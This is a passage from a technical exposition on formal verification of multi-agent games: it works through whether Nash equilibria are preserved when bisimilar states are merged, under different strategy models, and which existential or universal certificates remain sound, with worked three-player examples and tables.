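Gutierrez and colleagues state this for three of the sets. Bisimulation-invariant equilibria fit in between because a deviator can also follow a planned path with a strategy that acts the same way after bisimilar histories. Gutierrez and colleagues compare the result to the familiar fact that an equilibrium in deterministic strategies remains an equilibrium when the players may also randomise.

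For trace-based strategies, the result requires histories with the same labels to offer the same actions, a condition the theorem does not state. Without it, the result can fail. For example, suppose a single player with the goal F p first chooses between two unlabelled states. One offers the actions x and y, and y leads to p. The other offers only x, and x never leads to p from either state. A trace-based strategy must return an action available in both states, so it has to play x. No trace-based strategy can reach p, so all of them are trivially equilibria. But a player who remembers its first move can go to the state that offers y and play it, so none of these strategies is a computation-based equilibrium. In the three-player game, every action is available in every state, so the condition holds.

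### The three-player game under each model

The two versions of the three-player game show how much depends on the choice.

| Kind of strategy | Equilibrium in the larger game? | Equilibrium in the merged game? |
|---|---|---|
| computation-based | yes | yes |
| run-based | yes | no |
| bisimulation-invariant | no | no |
| trace-based | no | no |

With computation-based strategies, everyone plays a at the start, and player 3 plans to answer (b, a, a) with a′ and (a, b, a) with b. This is the original equilibrium with player 3's instructions rewritten in terms of actions. It is still an equilibrium in the merged game, where both deviations lead to s₁, because player 3 can tell who deviated from the actions instead of the state.

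The merged game contains no two bisimilar states, so all its run-based strategies are bisimulation-invariant. It has no run-based equilibrium, so it has no bisimulation-invariant equilibrium. By the preservation theorem, the larger game has no bisimulation-invariant equilibrium either. In trace-based play, player 3 must respond the same way to every second state without labels, and either player 1 or player 2 can exploit that response, as in the merged game.

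In three of the four rows, the answer is the same for both games, but the three rows do not all have the same answer. Preservation guarantees only that a reduction will not change the answer for a given kind of strategy, not that the real agents use that kind. Suppose the merged game is the real system and its agents see only states. An engineer who switches to computation-based strategies to make reduction safe will find an equilibrium that these agents cannot play. If the larger game is the real system, an engineer who switches to trace-based strategies will make the opposite mistake and conclude that there is no equilibrium when the agents do have one.

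Bisimulation-invariant and trace-based play agree in this example, but not in every game. Suppose the second step from s₁ in the larger game leads instead to copies of s₂, s₃ and s₄ with an additional label r, which appears in nobody's goal. The states s₁ and s₁′ still have the same labels, but they are no longer bisimilar, because their successors differ. A bisimulation-invariant strategy may now respond differently to them, which restores the equilibrium, but there is still no equilibrium in trace-based play.

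In the example, bisimulation-invariant strategies also let player 3 react to the difference between s₁ and s₁′ one step before r appears. Gutierrez and colleagues justify restricting players to these strategies by comparing a player with an outside observer, who cannot tell bisimilar states apart. But an outside observer who sees only labels and actions could not yet tell s₁ from s₁′. The restriction therefore makes more sense for players who see the states and ignore differences with no effect on the future than for players who see only the system's visible behaviour.

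### When a joint action can have several results

In many models the players' choices do not fully determine what happens next. A message may arrive or get lost, and the engineer may have no probability for either case. In a nondeterministic game structure, one joint action can lead to any of several states. A choice of strategies then allows a set of computations, so a player's goal has to be defined on sets. One natural goal is that every computation in the set satisfies γᵢ. Gutierrez and colleagues let a goal be any collection of acceptable sets and otherwise leave the definition of Nash equilibrium unchanged.

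"Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance" proves that bisimilar nondeterministic games still have the same computation-based and trace-based equilibria. Whenever one system takes a step, the other can take a step with the same joint action to a bisimilar state, so the same strategies allow the same set of outcomes in both. The paper does not cover bisimulation-invariant strategies in this setting, but the same matching works for them, because the states in two matched runs are bisimilar at every step and a strategy and its translation therefore prescribe the same actions. Run-based equilibria still may not survive, because the three-player counterexample is a special case of a nondeterministic game in which every joint action has just one result.

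The nesting of the equilibrium sets does not carry over to nondeterministic games. In a deterministic game, a player who remembers all joint actions can work out every state. Nondeterminism makes this impossible, so the player may know less than one who sees the state. Gutierrez and colleagues give an example in which the action a leads either to a state where only b is available or to one where only c is. A run-based strategy can choose the right action in each state, but no computation-based strategy exists, because it would have to return both b and c after the same history. The planning argument also fails, because a deviator who cannot predict the system's moves has no single path to write down.

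Trace-based strategies remain a special case of run-based ones, but no other inclusion between the three original kinds still holds. To model players that observe everything in a nondeterministic system, an engineer would have to let their strategies depend on both joint actions and states. The preservation theorem for computation-based strategies would then not apply, because states would again be an input.

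### Strategy Logic with a different kind of strategy

Strategy Logic, which can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium, distinguishes bisimilar games when its variables stand for run-based strategies. Gutierrez and colleagues keep the formulas but let the variables stand for computation-based or trace-based strategies. In either case, bisimilar games satisfy exactly the same formulas.

The proof works through a formula from the inside out. The critical case is ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ, "there is a strategy x such that φ". If a strategy f makes φ true in one game, f is also a strategy in the other game, and it makes φ true there by the previous step of the proof. With run-based strategies, f may have no counterpart in the other game. The result also covers strong and subgame-perfect equilibria for LTL goals, since Strategy Logic can express both.

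With run-based strategies, Strategy Logic can distinguish a game from its unwinding. Unwinding turns a game structure into an infinite tree with a separate node for every finite computation. The tree is bisimilar to the original, because each node behaves just like the state it stands for. A node also identifies every past joint action, so run-based strategies on the tree amount to computation-based strategies on the original. For example, the merged three-player game has no run-based equilibrium, but its unwinding has one.

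In *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic*, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2012) study One-Goal Strategy Logic, a better-behaved fragment in which each block of strategy quantifiers governs a single temporal goal. It is more expressive than ATL\* and can state, for example, that a prisoner has an escape plan such that, whatever the guards do, an accomplice who sees the guards' strategy can make the plan succeed. *Reasoning about Strategies* (2016) shows by unwinding that any formula of the fragment that is true in some game is also true in some tree.

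The fragment is tractable because one can choose its strategies separately at each history, using only what the other strategies do there. The formula for a Nash equilibrium is outside the fragment because the same strategies x₁, x₂ and x₃ must deal with a different goal for each possible deviator.

### What each model assumes about the players

Computation-based strategies require every player to see every other player's action at every step. Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015) choose run-based strategies in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* because, they argue, a player in a distributed system may see only the effect of an action and not the action itself.

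Their method for finding equilibria turns the original game into a contest between two players, one of whom proposes joint actions while the other tries to show that the proposals do not form an equilibrium. When an unexpected state appears, the method keeps a list of suspects, the players who could have caused it by changing only their own action. If everyone in the three-player game was supposed to play a, player 1 is the only suspect for s₁ in the larger game, but the merged game has two suspects, players 1 and 2. When strategies can depend on past actions, a deviation never leaves more than one suspect.

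Shorter lists also make the analysis easier. Bouyer and colleagues study the problem of finding an equilibrium with a required outcome when each player has a parity goal, a standard automaton-based goal that can encode LTL. If strategies can observe actions, the problem is in NP. If they cannot, it is hard for a class believed to be larger than NP, which contains the problems a polynomial-time program can solve with one batch of simultaneous questions to an NP solver. Computation-based strategies therefore make reduction safe and checking easier, but neither advantage is a reason to think that the agents can actually see one another's actions.

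Run-based strategies can also represent full observation, as Bouyer and colleagues point out, because the modeller can store the actions in the states, for example by replacing each state s with pairs (s, d), where d is the joint action that led there. In the three-player game this could multiply the number of states by up to sixteen. A minimiser would also remove this record, because (s, d) and (s, d′) have the same labels and the same future, so they are bisimilar and would be merged. The record is safe only if it also appears in the labels. If every label includes the last joint action, a trace contains the whole computation and trace-based strategies can do everything that computation-based ones can, but states reached by different actions can no longer merge. A compromise that allows more merging is to label only what the agents react to, such as the name of the last rule-breaker on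 the trading platform described earlier.

In many real systems, players see more than the resulting state but not every action. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, which studies when a group can work out who broke an agreement, notes that imperfect observation of actions is common in distributed systems. In *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (2019), players learn about deviations from their neighbours in a communication graph and end up with different lists of suspects. In one example, an unexpected move could have come from player 2, 3 or 4. If it came from player 2, player 4 can work this out, but player 0 still suspects players 2 and 3, and player 1 suspects all three.

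*Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) gives a three-player example in which everyone receives the same signal after each step but nobody sees the others' actions. After one kind of deviation, players 1 and 3 each know who is responsible, because each knows whether it deviated itself. Player 2 cannot tell which of them deviated, so it must find a way to punish both. A model that treated the players as seeing every action would wrongly assume that player 2 could punish only the actual deviator.

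Trace-based and bisimulation-invariant strategies have the opposite problem, because they forbid agents to react to things they may be able to see. If the agents on the trading platform can read the name of the last rule-breaker, they can act on it, even when the field affects nothing else and appears in no label. A designer who writes all the agents' software can impose the restriction. In a deterministic system this is safe, subject to the condition on available actions for trace-based strategies, because the planning argument shows that an agent that breaks the restriction and uses everything it sees still cannot gain by deviating alone. If the designer does not control the agents, they may react to the field and settle on equilibria that the restricted analysis leaves out.

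## In which games do strategies based on past states suffice?

A designer cannot tell other people's agents to ignore parts of the state that they can read. In some games this is unnecessary, because run-based equilibria survive merging even when strategies are unrestricted. In some of these games, the players can infer as much from past states after the merge as before. In others, merging removes evidence, but no player needs it to deter a deviation.

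### Two players

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that merging preserves run-based equilibria in every two-player game with trace-based goals, which depend only on the sequence of labels. All LTL goals are trace-based.

Call player 2's strategy winning against player 1 if player 1 misses its goal whatever it does in reply. Two strategies f₁ and f₂ then form a Nash equilibrium exactly when both of these hold:

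- if player 1 misses its goal, f₂ is winning against player 1;
- if player 2 misses its goal, f₁ is winning against player 2.

This turns a question about equilibria into one about winning strategies. *Synthesising Full-Information Protocols* (2023) calls it folklore that a winning strategy exists in a game graph exactly when one exists in any bisimilar graph, so merging bisimilar states does not affect whether one exists. An equilibrium needs slightly more, because the same two strategies must also produce the intended play when nobody deviates.

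The construction therefore has both players take the joint actions of the original equilibrium as long as the states match the intended play. When an unexpected state appears, player 2 tracks an imaginary play of the original game, as in the argument for ATL\*, and always attributes the new state to an action of player 1. If several actions would explain it, player 2 assumes the first in a fixed order. Player 1 does the same with the roles exchanged.

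Player 2 may be wrong about what player 1 did, but knows that player 1 did it. The old strategy wins against anything player 1 does, so this mistake does no harm. But in the merged three-player game, player 3 may blame the wrong player.

The construction keeps the labels of the intended play, so two bisimilar two-player games have the same equilibrium traces. The argument also extends beyond the theorem to games with any number of players and trace-based goals, provided that at most one player misses its goal in the equilibrium. Only that player has a reason to deviate, so the others can all explain any unexpected state by that player's actions. If they use the same fixed order, they share one imaginary play and can punish that player together. Merging can therefore destroy an equilibrium only if at least two players miss their goals in it, as players 1 and 2 do in the three-player game.

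### Goals that depend on more than labels

The result for two players fails if goals can depend on the actions themselves. Gutierrez and colleagues adapt their counterexample to show this. Player 1 first chooses a, b or c, while player 2 has only one action. In the larger game, b leads to s₁ and c leads to s₁′. In the merged game, both lead to s₁. At the second step, player 1 chooses a or b, and player 2 chooses a, b, a′ or b′. The goals are as follows:

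- Player 1 wins if it starts with b and the second step is (a, b) or (b, a), or if it starts with c and the second step is (a, b′) or (b, a′).
- Player 2 wins if player 1 starts with a, or if both choose the same letter at the second step, with or without a prime.

In the larger game, suppose player 1 starts with a and player 2 plans to choose a primed letter at s₁ and an unprimed one at s₁′. Player 2 then wins. Player 1 cannot win by switching to b, which would require an unprimed letter from player 2, or to c, which would require a primed one, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

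The merged game has no Nash equilibrium. Player 2 has a single planned response at s₁. If that response is unprimed, player 1 can start with b and then choose the other letter. If it is primed, player 1 can start with c and do the same. So player 1 has a profitable deviation whenever it loses. When player 1 wins, player 2 could have won instead by matching player 1's second letter.

Player 2 always knows that only player 1 can have deviated at the first step. But it can no longer tell whether player 1 chose b or c, and those two choices call for different responses.

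Goals that depend on the sequence of states fall between these two cases. Equilibria are preserved if the goals are closed, meaning that they don't distinguish between computations that the players may have to treat alike. Two finite computations are linked if they pass through the same states in at least one of the two games, and congruent if a chain of links connects them. A goal is closed if, whenever it contains an infinite computation, it also contains every other infinite computation whose finite prefixes are all congruent to the corresponding prefixes of the first.

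A chain can connect two computations even if they don't pass through the same states in either game. In an example from the same paper, the first steps (a, b) and (b, a) lead to the same state in one game, while (a, a) and (a, b) lead to the same state in the other, so the chain connects (a, a) to (b, a) through (a, b). A strategy that works in both games must respond to all three in the same way, so a goal that depends on the differences between them could require responses that no such strategy can give.

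The condition is simpler when the second game is the quotient of the first. Computations with the same states in the original also have the same states in the quotient, so two computations are congruent when they pass through the same merged states. A goal is closed if it depends only on the sequence of merged states. Player 1's goal in the counterexample is not closed, because it distinguishes b from c although both lead to the same merged state.

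### Games whose histories stay distinct

With three or more players, the safest case is a game in which past states reveal everyone's actions. Gutierrez and colleagues study one such class, Boolean game structures. Each player controls its own set of propositions and acts by choosing which of them will be true next. The label of the next state is the union of everyone's choices. For example, if player 1 controls p and player 2 controls q, the label {p} means that player 1 has just made p true and player 2 has made q false.

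These structures come from iterated Boolean games, in which players repeatedly set their variables. They are also used to analyse systems written in Reactive Modules, a specification language for model checkers such as MOCHA and PRISM.

In a Boolean game structure, every run-based strategy is bisimulation-invariant, because two histories that start at the initial state and pass through bisimilar states at every step must be identical. Their labels agree, so their joint actions agree, and because the game is deterministic, their states agree too. By the preservation theorem for bisimulation-invariant strategies, merging bisimilar states therefore preserves Nash equilibria for any number of players and for all three kinds of goal.

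The same proof works for any deterministic game in which no reachable state has two different successors that are bisimilar to each other. In such a game, two histories that start in the same state and stay bisimilar must visit the same states, because to diverge they would have to move from a shared state to different but bisimilar successors. All run-based strategies are therefore bisimulation-invariant, and the run-based equilibria of the game correspond one to one with those of its quotient.

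The two robots at the junction meet this condition, although their labels do not record actions. The merged states done-A and done-B are bisimilar, but done-A follows only A-over and done-B follows only B-over. A robot that remembers past states can still tell which one crossed first, because A-over and B-over remain separate. In the three-player game, s₀ leads to both s₁ and s₁′, so the condition fails at the first step.

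A tool could test for this with little computation. Once it has computed which states are bisimilar, it only needs to check whether any state has two different successors that are bisimilar to each other. A failed test does not prove that merging is unsafe, as two-player games show.

### Players who take turns

In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses the next state. If the play leaves its intended course, the owner of the last expected state is responsible. Brihaye and Goeminne (2020), in *On Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Turn-Based Reachability Timed Games*, prove that merging is safe in such games under two conditions:

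- bisimilar states belong to the same player;
- plays that pass through bisimilar states have the same winners and losers, in the game itself and in its quotient.

The game then has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a given list of winners and losers exactly when its quotient has one with the same list. This holds for any number of players, even in games with infinitely many states.

The proof uses uniform strategies, which move to bisimilar states after any two histories whose states are bisimilar step by step. Unlike a bisimulation-invariant strategy, a uniform strategy need not take the same action after both histories. The merging is also more permissive than in concurrent games, because it depends only on where a player can go, not on the names of the actions that lead there.

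A turn-based version of the earlier game with 0s and 1s shows the difference. Player 3 chooses first, then player 1, then player 2, and each sees the earlier choices. As before, an even sum leads to s₄, where player 3 wins, and an odd sum leads to s₁ or s₁′, where player 3 must let player 1 or player 2 win.

Player 3 could still respond differently at s₁ and s₁′, but it no longer needs to. Suppose player 2 always chooses the number that makes the sum even, and player 3 always answers an odd sum with s₂. Player 1 cannot change the outcome, because player 2 moves after player 1. Player 2 could make the sum odd, but then player 1 would win. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium and ignore the difference between s₁ and s₁′, so the merged game has the same equilibrium. Player 2's strategy is uniform but not bisimulation-invariant, since reaching s₄ from bisimilar states sometimes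 requires 0 and sometimes 1.

Brihaye and Goeminne turn any subgame-perfect equilibrium into a uniform one by choosing a representative from each class of bisimilar histories. Players keep their original moves at the representative, and at any other history in the class they move to a state bisimilar to the one chosen at the representative. Brihaye and Goeminne choose the representatives so that following the original strategies from one always leads to another, which keeps the original play and its winners.

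If a player could gain by deviating from the new strategies after some history, it could make a matching deviation after the representative of that history. From this matching deviation, we can construct a profitable deviation from the old strategies. That is impossible because the old strategies formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

A similar but shorter argument covers ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the play leaves its intended course in the merged game, everyone knows whom to punish, because merging preserves which player owns each state. If a player moves to a different state that is bisimilar to the expected one, the deviation is not visible in the merged game, but the others can continue as if it had not happened.

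Brihaye and Goeminne needed this theorem for timed games, which have uncountably many states because each state includes the readings of real-valued clocks. The standard reduction groups clock readings into regions. Two readings are in the same region if they have the same whole-number parts, the same clocks stand exactly at whole numbers, and the fractional parts are in the same order. These distinctions apply only up to the largest constant that the game compares a clock with, so there are finitely many regions, and merging turns an infinite game into a finite one. Using this quotient, Brihaye and Goeminne prove that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a timed game in which each player wants to reach a target has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with required winners and losers.

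### Is it enough to know who deviated?

The players' ability to still identify a deviator is neither sufficient nor necessary for equilibria to survive, although it would explain the results for the three-player game, the Boolean structures and the turn-based games.

Knowing who deviated is not sufficient for an equilibrium to survive merging. In the two-player game with action-based goals, everyone knows that player 1 deviated, and the equilibrium still disappears. It is not necessary either, because if player 3 has an extra action at s₁ and s₁′ that always leads to s₄, player 3 can answer any deviation with that action. The merged game then has an equilibrium even though player 3 cannot tell who deviated.

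The lists of suspects that Bouyer and colleagues keep give a more exact account for run-based strategies. If the players are supposed to take the joint action m at state s and the game moves to t, the list is

Susp((s, t), m) = { i : δ(s, m₋ᵢ, x) = t for some action x of player i }.

*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) points out that if t is the expected state, every player counts as a suspect, because no deviation has ruled anyone out. The suspect game is a two-player game built on these lists of suspects, in which Eve proposes the joint actions and Adam chooses the next states. A player stays on the list only if it has been a suspect at every step so far.

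Let L be the set of players who miss their goals in the intended play. Eve wins if every player in L who never leaves the list misses their goal in the actual play. Bouyer and colleagues prove that the intended play comes from a Nash equilibrium exactly when Eve has a winning strategy that produces this play whenever Adam follows her proposals.

In the three-player game, L contains players 1 and 2. In the larger game, Eve can propose (a, a, a) and then use player 3's punishments from the original equilibrium. In the merged game, players 1 and 2 are both suspects at s₁ and no proposal stops both, so Eve has no winning strategy.

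Merging states changes the game only by combining their lists of suspects, so a player is a suspect for the merged state if it was a suspect for any of the original states. An equilibrium is preserved if some response still stops every member of L on the combined list, however many suspects the list contains. This is also why adding a suspect who already achieves its goal does no harm.

The lists of suspects do not make the method impractical. Each suspect for an unexpected state must have had at least two actions to choose from, so a list of k suspects can arise only if the game's transition table has at least 2ᵏ entries. The list has 2ᵏ sublists, so there are no more sublists than entries in the table that the game already needs.

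Bouyer and colleagues also define game simulation, a relation that carries equilibria from one game to another. Each joint action in the first game must have a counterpart in the second that leads to a related state. And for each state that might follow in the second game, there must be a related state in the first whose list of suspects includes everyone on the second game's list. The players can then copy the response from the first game, because a response that stops everyone on the first list also stops everyone on the second. The two games' goals must also agree on related plays.

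This test rejects the step from the larger three-player game to the merged one. After the proposal (a, a, a), the merged s₁ has players 1 and 2 as suspects, while the related states in the larger game have only one each, player 1 for s₁ and player 2 for s₁′. But the test is stricter than necessary. In a two-player game, merging can make both players suspects where only one was before, yet it preserves trace-based equilibria because each player knows whether it deviated itself.

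### The comparison with economics

Economists met a similar problem in repeated games. A folk theorem describes which payoffs patient players can sustain in equilibrium when they play the same game repeatedly. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) studies players who cannot see one another's actions and receive only a public signal. The signal's probabilities depend on what everyone did, so any of several players may be responsible for a bad signal.

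Their condition of pairwise identifiability requires that the signals distinguish deviations by one player from deviations by another. Fix a joint action. For player i, form a matrix Πᵢ with one row for each action that i could take while the others keep to the plan. The row lists the probabilities of the signals. Let Πᵢⱼ be the matrix made by placing Πᵢ above Πⱼ. Players i and j are pairwise identifiable if

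rank Πᵢⱼ = rank Πᵢ + rank Πⱼ − 1.

The 1 is subtracted because both matrices include the case in which nobody deviates.

One can apply this to the first step of the three-player game by treating the next state as the signal. With the plan (a, a, a), the rows are:

| Action taken | Larger game: s₄, s₁, s₁′ | Merged game: s₄, s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 plays a | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| player 1 plays b | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
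| player 2 plays a | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| player 2 plays b | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each player's matrix has rank 2 in both games, so pairwise identifiability requires the combined matrix to have rank 3. It has rank 3 in the larger game but only rank 2 in the merged one, so merging destroys pairwise identifiability.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin also use a condition called individual full rank, under which the signals distinguish all of a single player's actions. The corresponding condition fails in the merged game of the two-player counterexample. Player 1 has three first actions, and that player's matrix has rank 3 in the larger game but rank 2 in the merged one, because b and c now produce the same signal.

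The folk theorem is a close analogy, but nothing about merging follows from it. It concerns one game repeated for ever by patient players who may randomise and can deter a deviation by shifting future payoffs after suspicious signals. In the games considered here, the state changes, a single step may decide the outcome, and goals are either met or missed. The added action that always leads to s₄ also shows that an equilibrium can survive without pairwise identifiability. Suspect games, by contrast, give a proved criterion for exactly the strategies and games in question.

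### Recording actions before merging

If a game meets none of these conditions, an engineer can make merging safe by changing the game's labels. The simplest way, mentioned earlier, is to add the last joint action to every state's label before merging. The argument for Boolean game structures then applies, because each state's label reveals the joint action that led to that state. This rule works for any number of players and also repairs the two-player counterexample.

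This can add many states, because a state that several joint actions lead to needs a separate copy for each. In the three-player game, four joint actions lead from s₀ to s₁ and another four to s₁′, so these two states become eight. Each of the three final states needs sixteen copies, because the players keep choosing actions after the game is decided. Together with s₀, this makes 1 + 8 + 48 = 57 states, no two of which are bisimilar.

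| What the labels record in addition to p and q | States after merging | Run-based equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | no |
| whether the state is s₁ or s₁′ | 6 | yes |
| the last joint action, at s₁ and s₁′ only | 12 | yes |
| the last joint action, everywhere | 57 | yes |

Most of the 57 states record actions that no longer matter. Recording the joint action only at s₁ and s₁′ reduces the number to 12. The full rule quickly becomes unusable in larger systems. If ten robots can each wait or move in one of four directions, there are 5¹⁰ joint actions, so a single state might need almost ten million copies.

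The six-state version is also the most faithful if the players really see only states. Full recording gives them information that the original game did not, and so may add equilibria that the real agents cannot play. To preserve the evidence they already have, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Compute which states are bisimilar.
2. Look for a reachable state with two different successors that are bisimilar to each other.
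3. If there is none, merge. Otherwise, give those successors different labels that appear in nobody's goal, and start again.

Each round separates at least two states that would otherwise have merged, so the procedure must end. When it does, the run-based equilibria of the original and reduced games match exactly. In the worst case, the procedure separates every state, and the reduced game is as large as the original. This happens in the three-player game, because s₁ and s₁′ were the only states that could merge. At the junction, the procedure adds no labels, and the quotient keeps its five states.

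## Which certificates carry over from the reduced model to the real system?

Adding labels until every equilibrium survives may undo most of the reduction, so an engineer may prefer to merge all bisimilar states and accept the loss of some run-based equilibria. In a deterministic game, merging can remove run-based equilibria but cannot add any. An existential certificate on the reduced model is therefore sound, because the equilibrium it relies on also exists in the real system. A universal certificate may be false, because merging may have removed an equilibrium that violates the property.

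### Comparing the equilibria of the two games

Let M be the real system and M′ its quotient. Both are deterministic, and all goals are LTL formulas. The two games have different states but the same computations, so we can compare their equilibria by the joint actions that result from them. Write C(M) for the set of computations that result from computation-based equilibria of M. Let R(M), B(M) and T(M) be the corresponding sets for run-based, bisimulation-invariant and trace-based equilibria. Then

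T(M) = T(M′) ⊆ R(M′) ⊆ R(M) ⊆ C(M) = C(M′).

The preservation theorems of Gutierrez and colleagues give the equalities at the two ends. The first and last inclusions follow from their result that extra observation can only add equilibria in a deterministic game. The result for trace-based strategies again requires the same actions to be available after histories with the same labels.

Gutierrez and colleagues do not state the middle inclusion, R(M′) ⊆ R(M), but it follows from the same theorems:

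1. Take a run-based equilibrium of M′. Rewrite each strategy as a computation-based one, which works out the merged states from the past joint actions. The rewritten strategies are still an equilibrium of M′, even if a deviating player may now react to joint actions.
2. M and M′ have the same computation-based equilibria. The rewritten strategies are therefore also an equilibrium of M, where they produce the same computation.
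3. In M, these strategies depend only on past states. A history s₀, …, sₖ of M determines the merged history [s₀], …, [sₖ], where [s] is the merged state that contains s, and the strategies use nothing else.
4. No player can gain in M by a computation-based deviation. Run-based deviations are a special case, so the strategies are a run-based equilibrium of M.

The opposite inclusion fails because a history of M′ does not determine a history of M, as the three-player game showed.

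The quotient M′ satisfies R(M′) = B(M). It never contains two different bisimilar states, so two histories of M′ that are bisimilar step by step are identical. Every run-based strategy of M′ is then bisimulation-invariant, which gives R(M′) = B(M′), and the preservation theorem for bisimulation-invariant strategies gives B(M′) = B(M). A run-based check on M′ is therefore correct for agents that see the states of M but never react to a difference between bisimilar histories. It misses exactly the equilibrium computations of M that require some player to react to such a difference.

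Each inclusion in the chain can be strict. In the original three-player game, R(M′) is empty but R(M) is not. If the merged game is itself the real system, R(M) is empty but C(M) is not. The variant with an extra label r on the last states has a run-based equilibrium but no trace-based one, and the same is true of its quotient.

The chain holds only for deterministic games, because the nesting of the equilibrium sets does not carry over to nondeterministic games. Games of chance also need separate treatment.

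### What follows for certificates

Let φ be the LTL property that the engineer wants to certify. A computation has the same labels in M and M′, so φ holds for it in both games or in neither, provided the engineer kept the labels in φ when merging. Whether a certificate carries over then depends on how the sets of computations compare. An existential certificate for one set also holds for any set that contains it, and a universal certificate also holds for any subset.

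The table shows which certificates are sound for each combination of the strategies in the check and the strategies that the real agents use.

| Strategies in the check on M′ | Real agents: trace-based | Real agents: bisimulation-invariant | Real agents: run-based | Real agents: computation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trace-based | both | existential | existential | existential |
| bisimulation-invariant | universal | both | existential | existential |
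| run-based | universal | both | existential | existential |
| computation-based | universal | universal | universal | both |

The second and third rows are the same because the two kinds of strategy coincide on a quotient. The column for run-based agents matters most because computer scientists usually assume that agents see states. In that column, no single check is sound for both kinds of certificate, so an engineer needs one of the first three rows for an existential certificate and the last row for a universal one.

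In their paper on the 2020 checking procedure, Gutierrez and colleagues state that E-Nash and A-Nash have the same answers in any two bisimilar games, which is why the bottom right cell of the table contains "both". The claim assumes that the agents use computation-based strategies, as the procedure does. If the agents see only states, the procedure's universal certificates remain sound, but its existential ones may rely on equilibria that the agents cannot play.

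A negative answer is also informative. If a run-based check on M′ finds an equilibrium that violates φ, the same equilibrium exists in M, so φ fails there too. If a computation-based check on M′ finds no equilibrium that satisfies φ, then M has no run-based equilibrium that satisfies φ.

Existential certificates are especially useful to a designer who controls the agents' software, such as the warehouse operator with two robots. The operator can search for a safe equilibrium on the small model and install its strategies in the real robots. Each robot uses a table to look up the merged state for each real state, then follows the strategy for the merged history. The second step of the proof shows that these strategies are stable even if a robot sees more than the designer assumed.

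### A certificate with no equilibrium behind it

The three-player game shows how a universal certificate can go wrong. Suppose s₄ is dangerous and has the label h ("hazard"), which appears in no player's goal. The designer wants a universal certificate for G ¬h ("the hazard never occurs"). The reduction still merges s₁ and s₁′, because they have the same labels and successors.

A run-based check on the merged game issues the certificate vacuously, because the merged game has no run-based equilibrium. The real game has one, and it leads directly to s₄, so the certificate is false for the real game.

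A program that reports only yes or no will not reveal the problem. It would approve F h ("the hazard eventually occurs") as well.

A Non-Emptiness check would reveal the problem with this certificate, because it returns "no" on the merged game. A "yes" would also have been reliable. Non-Emptiness is the existential question with a property that is always true, so if M′ has a run-based equilibrium, M has one too. However, also requiring the reduced model to have an equilibrium does not make universal certificates sound, as a small extension of the game shows.

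### A false certificate that is not vacuous

Give player 3 an extra action c at the start. Whatever players 1 and 2 do, c leads to a new state s₅, where the game stays for ever. The only label of s₅ is w. One can think of it as a settlement that player 3 may offer, and which satisfies everyone. The goals are now:

- player 1: F (p ∨ w)
- player 2: F (q ∨ w)
- player 3: G ¬(p ∨ q), as before.

Everything else stays the same, including the label h at s₄. The states s₁ and s₁′ are still bisimilar, and no other two states are. The real game has seven states and its quotient has six.

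Any choice of run-based strategies in the merged game leads to one of five plays:

| Play in the merged game | Players who miss their goals | Can one of them gain by deviating? |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, s₅, … | none | no |
| s₀, s₁, s₂, … | 2 and 3 | yes: player 3 can choose c at the start |
| s₀, s₁, s₃, … | 1 and 3 | yes: player 3 can choose c at the start |
| s₀, s₁, s₄, … | 1 and 2 | yes: the player whose letter player 3 guessed can choose the other letter at s₁ |
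| s₀, s₄, … | 1 and 2 | yes: player 1 or player 2, depending on player 3's plan for s₁ |

The last row works as it did before the extension. Player 3 has a single planned response at s₁, and either player 1 or player 2 can exploit it by changing its first letter.

The merged game therefore has equilibria, and they are exactly the strategy profiles in which player 3 starts with c. They all lead to s₅ without reaching the hazard, so G ¬h holds in every equilibrium.

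The old equilibrium still exists in the real game and leads to s₄. Players 1 and 2 still cannot gain by deviating alone, because player 3's two punishments work as before and only player 3 can take the game to s₅, where w is true. Player 3 could choose c and satisfy the other two players as well, but it has no reason to, because it achieves its goal in both s₄ and s₅.

The real game therefore has an equilibrium that reaches the hazard, although the reduced model passed both the universal check and the Non-Emptiness check.

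The example does not depend on the settlement at s₅ being better for the players than the hazard at s₄. With the goals used so far it is better, since all three players achieve their goals at s₅ and only player 3 does at s₄, so one could object that sensible agents would never settle on the hazardous equilibrium. This objection does not apply if players 1 and 2 keep their original goals, F p and F q, because they then miss them at both states and the settlement is no better for anyone. Choosing c still gives an equilibrium, because players 1 and 2 cannot prevent the move to s₅, and the other four rows of the table still contain a profitable deviation.

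### Why the two failures are the same

The two failures have the same cause, even though the merged game in the second example has equilibria. A construction that Gutierrez and colleagues use in their experiments shows this. They used it to compare their tool with others that could test whether a game has an equilibrium but could not directly answer E-Nash. For a game G and a property φ, they add two players, who control new variables x and y. The first has the goal φ ∨ (x ↔ y), and the second φ ∨ ¬(x ↔ y).

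If the play satisfies φ, both new players achieve their goals. Otherwise, exactly one of them fails, and that player could have succeeded by choosing the other value for its variable, so no equilibrium of the enlarged game violates φ. The enlarged game has an equilibrium exactly when some equilibrium of G satisfies φ.

A universal certificate for φ therefore holds exactly when the enlarged game for ¬φ has no equilibrium. For G ¬h, one of the two new players can always gain by deviating unless the hazard occurs, so every equilibrium of the enlarged game reaches s₄. The real game has an equilibrium that reaches s₄ and the merged game does not, so merging leaves the enlarged game without an equilibrium. Merging removed every equilibrium of the original game in the first example, and here it removes every equilibrium that violates the property.

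### Using computation-based strategies for universal certificates

A universal certificate is sound only if the check covers every equilibrium that the real agents can play. Computation-based strategies guarantee this, because R(M) ⊆ C(M′). In the extended game, a computation-based check on the six-state quotient finds the equilibrium that the run-based check missed, because player 3 can now tell from the actions who deviated. That equilibrium's play reaches s₄, so the check correctly rejects the certificate.

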